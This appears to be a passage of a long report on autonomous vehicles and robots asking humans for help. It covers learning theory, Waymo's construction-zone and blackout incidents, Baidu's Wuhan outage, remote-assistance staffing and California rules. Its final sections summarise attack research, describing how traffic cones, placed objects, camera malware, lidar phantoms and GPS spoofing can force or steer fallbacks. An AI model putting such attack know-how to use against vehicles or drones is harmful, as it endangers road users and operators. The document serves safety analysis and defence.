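Some earlier work judged an agent only by how well it did from the state it had reached. By that measure, an agent in Hell gets a perfect score, because no action there is better than any other. The 2025 paper instead compares the total rewards of the mentor and the agent when both start from the same state. An agent that goes to Hell while the mentor goes to Heaven falls short of the mentor's total by almost the maximum possible amount.

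They prove (Theorem 10) that, under similar conditions, the agent's average shortfall per step and the share of steps on which it asks for help both approach zero. The proof shows that any algorithm guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in every environment of the earlier kind must also earn nearly as much reward as the mentor. Its total shortfall is at most T + 1 times its bound on catastrophe regret, and since that bound shrinks towards zero, the average shortfall does too. The agent only learns to match the mentor, so if the mentor performs badly, the agent may too.

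Questions also become rare sooner. By the same rough calculation, a run must be 16 times as long to halve their share when each input is one number, and about 4 million times as long when each input is ten numbers. The second run is still impractically long, and Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They suggest starting the agent with recorded examples so that it doesn't have to ask about every kind of situation.

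A harder limitation is that the agent has to measure perfectly how similar two situations are. The paper gives the example of two spots on an X-ray, 3 mm and 3.1 mm wide, which probably carry a similar risk of cancer. But if the risk jumps above 3 mm, the agent's measure of similarity has to treat the two as very different. As the paper notes, this requirement amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built.

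### If the mentor does not answer

In both papers, the mentor answers every question before the agent has to act. The 2025 paper says that a mentor may not always be available and proposes research on cautious learning without one. An agent might learn from bad but survivable experiences, as a person becomes more careful about food after serious food poisoning.

A missing answer does the most damage when the agent asked because the input was unfamiliar. The agent still has to act, and local generalization no longer keeps the harm from a mistake small. Suppose it asks 1,000 such questions, 5% go unanswered, and each resulting guess has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is then (1 − 0.05 × 0.02)^1000, or about 37%. In the theorems, the number of questions can grow without limit, so if the share of unanswered questions and the risk per guess stay fixed,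 that chance could become arbitrarily small in a long enough run.

A fallback can make up for most of this. If the agent enters a safe mode when an answer is missing, and doing so has a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, its chance of survival rises to 99.5%. The guarantee for asking therefore depends on a good fallback unless the mentor is perfectly reliable. In practice, answers are also most likely to be missing when the agent most needs them, because a storm can both create an unfamiliar situation and cut the link.

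In the model, no time passes while the mentor thinks. But a car moving at 30 m/s on a freeway covers 300 metres in ten seconds, so it needs a safe way to wait. *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, by the law professor Smith, discusses robotaxis that stopped in intersections and traffic lanes during a power cut in San Francisco. Smith writes that he doesn't know what Waymo's system does while it waits for remote assistance, in which staff answer a car's questions without driving it. He wants SAE to add a minimum standard to its definition of a minimal risk condition, which would make it harder for a stop in an intersection to qualify.

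### A navigation robot that learned when to ask

Igbinedion (2023), in *Learning When to Ask for Help*, added a small second network to a simulated robot that could already navigate buildings with a camera, though not very well. The robot's original navigation program stayed unchanged. The new network learned to decide at each step whether the robot should continue alone or hand the step to an expert. It received a reward when the robot made progress or reached its goal, and a penalty whenever it used the expert. During training, a route planner that knew the shortest path served as the expert.

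The robot then had to stop within 25 cm of a target in simulated buildings that it had not seen before. The size of the penalty determined how much help it used:

| Penalty for using the expert | Trips that reached the goal | Share of expert help |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.9% | 71.4% |
| Medium | 90.6% | 30.0% |
| High | 62.2% | 12.6% |
| No expert available | 52.3% | 0% |

The medium penalty looks like the best compromise. Compared with no penalty, it lowers the success rate by about 5 percentage points but cuts the help used by more than half. Even so, the expert handles 30% of a trip, which is closer to driving part-time than to answering an occasional question.

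In a second test, a person with a joystick replaced the planner in a simulation of a university building. The robot succeeded on 92.9% of trips with 23.2% help. Alone, it succeeded on 7% of trips in a set of 14 and on 9% in a set of 100. The test with a person also appears to have had 14 trips, since 13 successes out of 14 is 92.9%. If so, the true success rate could plausibly be from 66% to almost 100%, but even 66% would be far higher than the robot's success rate alone.

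Oddly, the robot used proportionally less help in this building than in the earlier ones, although it almost always failed there on its own. A robot that judged its own abilities well should have asked more often. Perhaps a few well-timed corrections were enough, or the person steered more effectively than the planner. The amount of help a machine requests is therefore a poor guide to how badly it would do alone. In both tests the expert was always available and a wrong turn only delayed the robot, so the results don't show how the method would perform when nobody answers or a mistake can't be undone.

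### Waymo's construction zones

These triggers don't help if the machine treats a dangerous situation as an ordinary one. In November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, banned Waymo from operating or testing them on the state's freeways. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes what led to the order. On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it.

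According to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), the DMV banned Waymo's robotaxis from California freeways on 11 November because of "recurring incursions" into zones where people were working. Neither the DMV's statement nor Waymo's reply explains why the cars didn't stop or ask for help. Waymo said that nobody was hurt on Route 101 and that it had also restricted freeway driving in its other markets.

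Waymo had given an explanation for similar incidents in the spring. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a recall notice that the company filed with the US road-safety regulator, lists them:

1. In Phoenix, on 11 and 19 April, Waymo cars failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones six times.
2. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed freeway lanes.
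3. Waymo restricted freeway driving the next day, and in June decided to recall all 3,871 cars that could drive on freeways without a driver.
4. It began installing new software on 16 June and returning to freeways on 25 June, although MyNewsLA dates the return to late July.

According to the notice, the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. A car that doesn't recognise the zone estimates its chance of error as near zero, and one that detects the cones but gives too much priority to another hazard has misjudged the losses. In both cases, the decision rule gives the car no reason to ask for help.

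The new software was supposed to improve recognition, correct the priorities and slow the car down when it detects that it may be in a construction zone. Slowing down on a suspicion is a good idea because a brief delay does much less harm than hitting a worker. Waymo also expanded remote assistance for cars that have already entered a zone. The November incidents show that these changes weren't enough, but no cause has been published, so outsiders can't tell whether the old faults persisted or new ones appeared.

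Detecting a hazard doesn't guarantee an adequate response either. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers Waymo's May recall over flooded roads. On faster roads, a car that had detected a possibly impassable flooded lane might "slow but not stop". Slowing gives the car more time to ask for help, but if it keeps moving, it can reach the water before an answer arrives.

Information from outside the car could cover some of what its sensors miss. The Phoenix construction zones were planned in advance, so a list of closures could have kept the cars away. Waymo says it has since improved how it identifies such zones. The operator can also apply the repeated-failure trigger to a whole fleet. One car driving between cones might be an isolated error, but a second at the same place is a good reason to reroute the rest of the fleet and have a human look at the road.

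People nearby may notice the problem first. In ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone*, a passenger named Slade recalls that his car tried to merge into other lanes, then drove through the cones and sped up. A highway patrol car followed, with someone shouting "Stop Waymo". Marron and colleagues want machines to accept this kind of unrequested help, but by Slade's account the car didn't respond. It eventually left the construction zone and took an exit into a residential neighbourhood.

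To return to California's freeways, Waymo has to give the DMV evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. A log of the questions its cars asked would leave out every construction zone they entered without asking, so Waymo would also need an independent record of closures, such as the road authority's, to compare with where its cars drove.

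## When many machines need help at once

The rule for when to ask assumes that an answer is always equally easy to get. In practice, answers are harder to get when many other machines are asking, because they share the same staff. This hardly matters while their problems are unrelated. If one car needs help with a fallen branch at noon and another needs help with a badly parked van at one, the same person can help both. But a common cause, one event that affects many machines, makes the questions arrive at the same time. A power cut can leave every driverless car in a city needing help within minutes. It can also shut down the phone masts that carry their questions and jam the roads that recovery crews need.

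### A queue of robotaxis

Suppose a company runs 1,000 driverless cars, each car asks for help once an hour on average, and each answer takes 30 seconds. Answering them all takes 30,000 seconds of staff time an hour, or the full time of about 8.3 people. Nine people could keep up without delays if the requests came at even intervals, but requests come at random, sometimes several at once. By the standard formula for such queues, a car waits 34 seconds on average with nine people on duty and only 1.4 seconds with 12. The company therefore puts 12 people on duty, who together can give 1,440 answers an hour.

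Then a blackout makes each car request help every five minutes. The cars now send 12,000 requests an hour, and the backlog at first grows by 10,560 an hour. That growth soon slows, because a car that has stopped to wait sends no new requests. If each car drives for five minutes after an answer and then asks again, the queue settles with about 120 cars driving, 12 getting an answer and 868 waiting for about 36 minutes each.

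The staff are now giving more answers than on a normal day, yet 88% of the fleet is stationary. Twelve people fall behind once each car asks more than about 1.4 times an hour, which is only about 40% above the usual rate and far below one question every five minutes. If the lights came back on and the cars returned to one question an hour, the staff would still need a little over an hour to clear the queue.

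### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco on the Saturday before Christmas, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo designed its robotaxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but a car may ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to cross. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company introduced these checks out of caution when its fleet was new. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many confirmation requests in a short time that the answers were delayed.

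Two filings with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger services, give most of the details. Waymo (2026) submitted one in January. The other, SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), also speaks for the city's police, fire and emergency departments. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) adds the mayor's text messages. Together they give this sequence:

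| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | Waymo begins to detect dark traffic lights. |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the burning substation, find a Waymo car blocking traffic and have to move it. |
| 3:00 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power. |
| 5:00 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise far above their usual volume, and answers slow down. |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out for Natoma Street, and a stopped Waymo car blocks its way. City staff call Waymo at 5:28 and again at 5:55. The ambulance arrives 40 minutes late. |
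| 5:32 p.m. | Fire crews set out for a fire near Grant Avenue. The city tells robotaxi companies to avoid the area, and repeats the message at 5:37. A Waymo car blocks one of the crews. |
| 5:46 p.m. | The mayor texts Waymo's chief executive about the blocked fire truck. |
| 5:53 p.m. | A dispatcher who called about the same car is still on hold. |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service. |
| 6:00 to 8:00 p.m. | The city receives more reports of problem cars than at any other time that day. |

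Waymo hasn't explained why the surge began about five hours after the first signals failed. The sun set shortly before 5 p.m., which may have made dark signals harder to interpret, but this is only a guess.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, an average of about two per car. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) gives the number of stops as the number of cars when it reports more than 1,500 confused robotaxis. Waymo attributes some of the stops to ordinary congestion and reports that the car drove on by itself after more than 96% of all the stops.

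People had to retrieve the remaining cars manually. SFCTA (2026), the county's transportation authority, counts at least 63 such cases. Waymo's spokesperson told KQED that the company's own crews or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and first responders retrieved two. The city's records list at least four incidents in which first responders moved a car. These differences are small, and the number of retrievals matters less than where the cars stood and for how long, which Waymo has not published.

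SFMTA identified 42 incidents involving robotaxis from 2 p.m. to midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, a stopped Waymo car blocked public transport, in one case for 41 minutes. The agency thinks the true numbers were much higher, because its staff were too busy to record everything. The fire department had 58% more calls than on an average day, and the emergency line had about 40% more, most of which were unrelated to robotaxis.

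The telephone line for first responders failed at the same time as the queue for cars. Dispatchers called it 31 times for a total of over two and a half hours, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The line had also failed during an emergency in June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls totaling 38 minutes without getting effective help. The mayor had to text Waymo then too.

### A late answer is not a lost link

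Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that outside experts first suspected the blackout had cut the mobile network. In its later accounts, Waymo blamed the backlog and didn't mention a lost connection. If that's right, the link was working, so a fallback for a lost link would not have started.

Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, described a broader rule in a letter to Senator Edward Markey, who was investigating remote assistance. If nobody answers a truck's request "for whatever reason", the truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo wrote to Markey that its cars pull over when they lose communications or cannot keep a stable connection, and that they resolve the vast majority of their questions themselves before an agent answers. However, Waymo's cars stood and waited at some dark traffic signals.

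For a car in an intersection, an answer that takes 20 minutes is about as useful as none. The timeout should therefore start when the car asks for help, even if its connection is working. Waymo treats its fallback procedures as confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether its cars had such a timeout. Even if they did, gridlock may have left some of them with nowhere to go.

### The critics' diagnosis

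Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to be at fault. He called the event an "operational management failure", because the company could not help so many cars at once. He thought it should have suspended service as soon as its cars started having trouble. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, told Axios that the blackout was not unusual, since "California loses power all the time."

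A few days after the blackout, Smith wrote that he suspected the company managed its queue badly. Sorting and assigning requests poorly can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone would. He also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Suppose five cars stand in a line and only the front one has a clear road. If staff answer them in random order, the front car is third to get an answer, on average. The earlier answers may be wasted, because the situation will have changed by the time those cars can move, and they may have to ask again.

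The timeline supports Koopman's point about timing. Waymo suspended service 55 minutes after the surge began, and in the queue example most of the fleet would have been stationary long before that. Most reports to the city came after the suspension, because ending new trips doesn't move a car that is already stuck. Waymo also had a warning at 3 p.m., when its own buildings lost power.

There is a case for waiting, though. The cars had handled dark signals for about five hours without much trouble, apart from incidents like the one at the substation. The blackout had also disrupted the city's trains, so people needed other transport. Parking the fleet at noon would have taken hundreds of cars away from them to prevent a problem that might never have occurred. An early pause is easier to defend if the company starts it when requests for help rise, rather than whenever the power fails.

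Waymo has since made changes along these lines. An internal alert now goes off when requests about dark signals rise suddenly. Staff can mark a region as blacked out, so the cars there have more context and send fewer requests. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo's representatives apologised and described better training for hotline staff and a triage system for urgent problems. They declined to tell the city's supervisors how long the cars had blocked traffic, how many vehicles each remote operator supports or when the company would have more capacity. They also had no figure for how many extra staff the company had hired for surges.

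Waymo told the CPUC that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues that the commission's rule-making should address. The city wants the commission to make companies write emergency plans, test them with local agencies and update them as their fleets grow. It has also asked for data on the number, duration and location of the stops, which it needs for planning. Waymo says most of this information is confidential. That is hard to justify, because the cars stopped on public streets where anyone could see them.

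### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Three months later, Baidu's robotaxi fleet in Wuhan, China, Apollo Go, stopped more abruptly. People began calling the police at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A police statement confirmed that numerous cars had stopped in the middle of roads and could not move. The Star's *Robotaxi outage caused by ‘system failure’* (2026) reported that the police also said passengers had got out safely and nobody was hurt. The police gave a "system failure" as the preliminary cause.

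Other details come from less formal sources. The commonly cited figure of at least 100 cars comes from a traffic police officer in a video, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). The officer said that the doors opened but that some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic. Local media reported waits of nearly two hours. *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026) reports that some of the cars were on overpasses and elevated roads, where being able to open the doors does little to help passengers. 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese commentary published 100 days later, also reports several rear-end collisions.

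Passengers had mixed results when they asked for help. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) repeats the account of one passenger whose screen showed that staff would arrive in about five minutes. When nobody had come after ten, the passenger pressed the SOS button and reached an agent within seconds. The agent blamed a network fault, offered a refund and said the passenger could get out. In 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), another passenger said the system kept cutting off emergency calls, and that it took more than 20 calls to the ordinary customer line to reach anyone.

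The most common explanation is that the cars stopped where they were because they lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers. 数智研究社 presents this as fact but cites no investigator or document. TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) reports only that industry analysts suspected either a cloud fault or a software flaw. A loss of contact fits the simultaneous stops and what the agent told the passenger, but Baidu had not published a cause by early September.

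If the theory is right, the Wuhan failure, unlike the one in San Francisco, did not require a surge of questions, because every car depended on the same cloud service and had the same fallback. Other drivers can steer around a single car that stops in its lane, but a hundred cars stopped on a city's main roads also delay the people sent to move them. Designers can overlook this if they test the fallback on one car at a time.

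Apollo Go suspended its service in Wuhan the next day. On 2 April an official at the city's transport bureau said an investigation was under way and the authorities would publish its results. Later in the spring China stopped issuing new permits for driverless cars nationwide, as S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses* also reported. Gioino, citing Bloomberg, writes that companies could not add cars, start new tests or expand to more cities. In July San Vicente (2026) reported in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* that China was granting authorisations again.

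Robotaxis returned to parts of Wuhan in early August, about four months after the stoppage. Users could order them in three outlying districts, although in one they waited a long time without getting a car. FintecDaily noted on 5 September that Baidu had still not disclosed what triggered the failure or what it had changed. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether the failure could happen again.

A draft mandatory national standard, completed in June, directly addresses the suspected weakness. According to 数智研究社, it requires a car with an unstable connection or no working remote assistance to find a reasonable course of action using its onboard systems, and not to leave the problem to remote staff. The rule's value will depend on what counts as reasonable, since a car can also stop in its lane using only onboard systems.

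### What companies disclose about staffing

On the day of the Wuhan stoppage, Senator Edward J. Markey published the results of his investigation. His office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, states that all seven US companies he asked refused to say how often their cars need human help. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the practices he found as a patchwork, with large differences in staff qualifications and response times.

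Waymo says it has about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars, or roughly one agent for every 43 cars. In its letter, Waymo nevertheless treats the ratio of operators to vehicles as confidential. About half the agents work in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines. Waymo forecasts demand by city and time of day, and says answers take "a matter of seconds" on average.

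If each answer takes 30 seconds, 70 agents can handle 8,400 questions an hour, or 2.8 for each of 3,000 cars. At ten seconds an answer, they can handle 8.4 per car an hour. People outside the company can't tell whether that is enough, or how close Waymo is to its limit, without knowing how often cars ask for help on a normal day and how much more often they ask in an emergency. Waymo also certifies each agent only for particular kinds of request, so fewer than 70 may be able to answer any one question.

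Markey's office concentrates on a different delay, the time a signal takes to travel between a car and its assistant. The companies' averages ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds one way, and Waymo's signals took 250 milliseconds to or from the Philippines and 150 within the United States. Such differences can matter when a person steers a car remotely, but they made no practical difference to cars that waited for minutes in San Francisco. Distant staff have an advantage in a local disaster, because it doesn't cut the power in their building. May Mobility, another of the seven companies, has all its remote assistants at its headquarters in Ann Arbor, Michigan, so one event there could affect them all.

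US accident investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant, although all the companies assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. If a company responds to a surge by making its staff answer faster, they may make more of these errors, and the cars may not catch them.

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, described the most direct protection against overload. It monitors how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, brings in more of them, moves work to another centre or reduces the number of robotaxis available to customers. It gave no thresholds or examples of having done this, so the policy is promising but unproven.

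### California's April 2026 rules

California approved new rules for driverless cars on 28 April 2026. They had been in preparation since 2024, so the state didn't write them in response to the blackout, but several would have applied to it. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) summarises the main changes, and a briefing for legislators, California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), adds details:

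- Emergency calls: from 1 July 2026 a company must answer first responders within 30 seconds, both on a dedicated telephone line and through a voice link in the car. The person who answers has to know the car's situation.
- Emergency zones: officials can declare an area off limits. The company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it.
- Remote assistants: they need training, certification and a valid driving licence, which may be foreign. They must be able to immobilise a car, bring it to a controlled stop and follow first responders' instructions.
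- Loss of communication and other failures: a company has to explain how its cars reach a minimal risk condition, and how they make a controlled stop if they can't reach one. It must also describe the delays on its remote link and how it tested that operations can cope with them.
- Enforcement: the DMV can limit a company's fleet size, area, hours or permitted weather. Under the 2018 rules it could only suspend or revoke a permit.

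The 30-second rule would have greatly shortened the dispatcher's 53-minute wait, but it covers only calls from emergency officials. Neither summary includes a time limit for answering a car or a minimum number of assistants per vehicle. A company could therefore meet the rule by moving staff from answering cars to answering phones, which would leave more cars stopped in the road and give officials more reason to call.

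The two-minute rule has a similar gap. It limits how long a company can take to send the instruction, but a boxed-in car can't carry it out. During the Grant Avenue fire, the city sent its first message to avoid the area at 5:32 p.m., and 21 minutes later a dispatcher was still on hold about the car blocking the street. Three days after the telephone rule took effect, Waymo cars sat in gridlock after the Fourth of July fireworks until their batteries apparently ran out, and a quick answer on the telephone would not have moved them either.

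Companies must also report each "immobilization", including how long it lasted, whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle and whether several cars from the same company stopped together. This is the right information to collect, but California DMV's *Order to Adopt* defines the term narrowly. The car must be in an active lane and unable to continue until someone retrieves or drives it. A car that waits half an hour for an answer and then drives off doesn't count, so more than 96% of the long stops on 20 December would not appear in the reports. The CPUC's definition, which covers stops of two minutes or more, would include them, but Waymo wants to keep the CPUC's detailed data confidential.

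### Comparing the remedies

The queue example can also show how much each remedy helps. In every row, the blackout continues and the starting point is 1,000 cars that ask for help every five minutes and share 12 staff.

| Change | Cars waiting | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 868 | 36 minutes |
| Twice as many staff | 736 | 15 minutes |
| Half as many questions per car | 748 | 31 minutes |
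| Half the fleet parked | 368 | 15 minutes |
| All three of these together | About a dozen | Under 30 seconds |
| 90% fewer questions per car | 2 | 6 seconds |

Each of the moderate changes fails on its own, but together they nearly eliminate the queue because their effects multiply. Extra staff take the longest to arrange. The company would need more than 90 people to cope through staffing alone, and most of them would have little to do on a normal day. It could train employees from other departments as a reserve, but they would get little practice and would start work in the middle of an emergency.

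Reducing the number of questions is cheaper and takes effect at once. A thousand cars that meet dark signals in the same blackout mostly send the same question, so one person can answer for all of them by marking the area on a map. This risks removing a check the company once considered necessary. Waymo's 7,000 crossings are encouraging, and KQED reports that by the company's account they passed without incident, but zero accidents in 7,000 crossings are statistically compatible with an accident rate as high as about one in 2,300 crossings. Some of those cars also had a human's confirmation before they crossed, so the record doesn't show how well they would do without it.

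Triage changes who waits, but not the average wait. With 12 people giving 30-second answers, one of them becomes free every 2.5 seconds on average. A car blocking an ambulance could therefore get help almost immediately, even with 868 others in the queue, if the system has information about the ambulance. A dispatcher's call is often the best source of that information, so the hotline should feed directly into the cars' queue. Cars at the front of a blocked line should also get help before those behind them.

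Pausing the fleet is the only remedy that also clears the streets, and it works best while the cars can still move. In the example, normal demand uses 69% of the staff's time, so the company could stop accepting new trips when that figure reaches 80% and start parking cars at 90%. These thresholds are guesses that the company would have to test in drills. The cars should go to nearby side streets and car parks before they head for a depot, since the depots may have lost power too.

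If a sudden loss of the cloud connection stopped the cars in Wuhan, more staff, triage or an early pause would have done little to help, because Baidu's staff would have had no warning and no way to reach the cars. Each car then has to get out of the traffic lane by itself. The company should test this on a closed track or in simulation by cutting the connection to many cars at once, because cars that all head for the same hard shoulder can block one another there too.

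## Attacks that trigger the fallback on purpose

Designers make fallbacks predictable so that operators know what a machine will do when it loses contact or detects a hazard, but an opponent can use the same knowledge. If a drone flies home whenever its link drops, anyone who can jam the link can end its mission.

Keeping the fallback behavior secret gives little protection when anyone can buy the machine and test it. *Tractor Beam* (Noh, Kwon and colleagues, 2019) examines four consumer drones. Three of the manuals did not explain what the drone does when its satellite signal fails, so the researchers disturbed the signal and observed how the drones responded.

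An opponent can have three different aims:

- Stopping the machine. It does no useful work while it is in its fallback, and it may block others.
- Steering it through its fallback. The fallback moves the machine, or makes it depend on a signal that the opponent can fake.
- Exhausting the people who answer. False alarms take up their time until genuine requests go unanswered.

False alarms also matter more when an opponent can cause them. A timeout chosen for ordinary dropouts may cause one needless fallback in 1,000 flying hours, which hardly matters. Someone with a jammer can cause one on every flight and choose where it will do the most harm.

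### Traffic cones in San Francisco

In July 2023 a group of anti-car activists called Safe Street Rebel began disabling San Francisco's robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their hoods. AFP's *San Francisco's race for robo-taxis cleaves sharp divide over safety* (2023) reports that one car switched on its hazard lights and stopped in the middle of the road, and that this happened dozens of times in a week. KQED describes the same response. In a video quoted by Fortune (2023), the activists said that "anyone can do it". They wanted attention as the state prepared to decide whether Waymo and Cruise could operate around the clock.

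Stopping is a defensible response to an unexplained object on the hood, which could block a sensor or be the result of a collision. But KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis* reports that the cars then stayed stuck until a technician came to reset them. A protester could therefore force the company to send out a technician by spending a few seconds placing a cone.

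Mission Local followed a group of activists that stopped one Waymo and one Cruise car within 45 minutes. In the activists' experience, company teams could arrive in as little as ten minutes, so one crew could roughly keep up with one group. Ten groups would stop 20 cars in the same time. If each rescue took a crew 15 minutes, the companies would need about seven crews, and all of them would have to drive through the traffic the stopped cars were holding up.

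These reports are weak evidence about today's robotaxis, because the software has changed many times since. But they show that a person can attack a fallback without any technical skill.

### Harmless objects beside the road

In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) looked for ways to stop a driverless car with objects that, unlike the cones, neither touch the car nor block its way. They call the result semantic denial of service. An ordinary denial-of-service attack overloads a computer until it can't respond. In the semantic kind, the computer works normally but treats a harmless situation as dangerous, so the car brakes hard, stops for good or gives up a turn or lane change that it needs.

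The team tested three planning programs from two open-source driving systems, Baidu's Apollo and Autoware. A planning program decides when the car should drive on, stop or change lanes. The researchers defined situations in which a car should clearly continue, such as when every obstacle is outside its lane. Their tool then generated arrangements of boxes, parked bicycles, vehicles and pedestrians that fit those situations, and kept varying the ones that brought the planner closest to deciding not to continue.

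It found nine previously unknown flaws, with at least one in each program. Seven could stop the car permanently, another could keep it from reaching its destination, and the last could cause an emergency stop. In one simulation, a car running Autoware stopped for cardboard boxes beside an empty lane and was still there 30 minutes later. In another, Apollo mistook bicycles parked off the road for traffic waiting its turn at a junction, and never drove on. The team also recorded sensor data from a real car with a human driver and fed it to Autoware's planner, which decided to stop at every point in the recording.

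Only one of the nine flaws was probably a programming mistake. The other eight came from generous safety margins or cautious guesses about what other road users would do. For example, the planner adds a margin around each object, and the margins around two objects can make it treat a clear lane as too narrow. Smaller margins would fix this but might also remove protection the car needs. Wan and colleagues suggest margins that shrink as the car slows down. This seems sensible, since a slow car needs less room, but they left the design to future work.

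A help request may not free the car either. The paper cites a video of a Waymo car stuck near traffic cones that were not blocking the road. The car asked for remote help twice, which made matters worse, and a crew eventually had to drive out to it.

The researchers could not test commercial software, so the nine flaws are weak evidence of how many a robotaxi's software has. But commercial developers have the same reason to be cautious, because a single fatal crash can end their business.

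### Choosing the worst moment

Random faults don't reliably show what a deliberate attack can do. In *ML-driven Malware that Targets AV Safety* (Jha, Cui and colleagues, 2020), simulated malware altered the camera images sent to the Apollo driving software, which then miscalculated where nearby vehicles and pedestrians were heading. The malware used a small neural network to time the interference.

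| Interference | Runs with forced emergency braking | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted | 640 of 851 | 75% |
| Random object, moment and duration | 3 of 131 | 2% |

With only 131 random runs, the true rate under random interference could be as high as about 7%, which is still less than a tenth of the targeted rate. A developer who tested only random interference would have concluded that the car rarely brakes for no reason.

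The study assumes a powerful attacker who has the software's source code and access to the car's live camera feed. Such an attacker can do worse than make the car brake, since the same malware caused accidents in 299 of 568 runs.

Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025), in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, simulated attacks that need no malware in the car. The attacks make its lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, detect obstacles that aren't there. A phantom obstacle triggered emergency braking in 41.8% of highway runs, and in nearly three quarters of those cases it lasted less than 0.3 seconds. Sudden braking on a highway can cause a rear-end collision.

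This study used simple controllers, and the researchers inserted the false detections directly instead of attacking a real sensor, so the 41.8% is not an estimate for any car on sale. The result still suggests that the 2020 weakness comes from a common kind of braking logic, not just from one version of Apollo.

### Leading a drone away

Noh and colleagues, mostly at KAIST in South Korea, wanted to remove hostile drones from places such as airports. Guards can jam a drone to make it hover or land, but any explosives it carries are then still at the site they are protecting. The team investigated whether false satellite signals could lead the drone away instead.

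With government approval, the researchers tried this ten times on each of three real drones. They steered the fourth model, the 3DR Solo, only in simulation.

| Drone | After losing the satellite signal | When a signal returns | Largest error in direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Phantom 3 Standard | Hovers, using only a pressure sensor to hold its height | Hovers by satellite position | About 19° |
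| DJI Phantom 4 | Hovers, using optical sensors | Hovers by satellite position | Under 3° |
| Parrot Bebop 2 | Hovers | Resumes its route | 10° |
| 3DR Solo | Holds its height | Stays in its fallback until the pilot acts | Under 9° |

The first three models treated the false signal as a recovery. The DJI drones tried to stay in one place, so when the signal made them appear to drift one way, they flew the other way. The Bebop returned to its route but calculated its course from a false position. A 19° error would put a drone 33 metres to one side after 100 metres of flight, and an attacker who is watching can correct the error during the flight.

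The Solo was harder to steer. Once in its fallback, it ignored satellite signals, so a crude attack could only stop it. To steer it, the researchers had to keep it out of the fallback by starting with false signals that matched the real ones, which takes more precision and more expensive equipment.

Waiting for a human, as the fallback rule requires, made the Solo harder for an attacker to steer, but it also kept the robotaxis with cones on their hoods stuck in the road. A designer has to decide whether an attacker would do more harm by steering the vehicle or by stopping it. Steering is probably worse for a drone that can fly into a crowd or across a border, but stopping may well be worse for a taxi on a busy street.

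The four drones are old models, and newer ones may recover differently. But attackers can still fake the signal, because civilian GPS lacks authentication and encryption, as *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026) points out. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) lists a case outside the laboratory in which spoofing interfered with the missions of US border-protection drones near Mexico.

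### Iran's capture of an RQ-170

The best-known possible case of steering involves the RQ-170, a stealthy US reconnaissance drone. Its operators lost contact with it on 29 November 2011, and Iranian television showed it largely intact in early December. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*, an unnamed engineer who was working on the captured drone gives this account:

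1. Iranian specialists jammed the drone's communications, which forced it onto autopilot.
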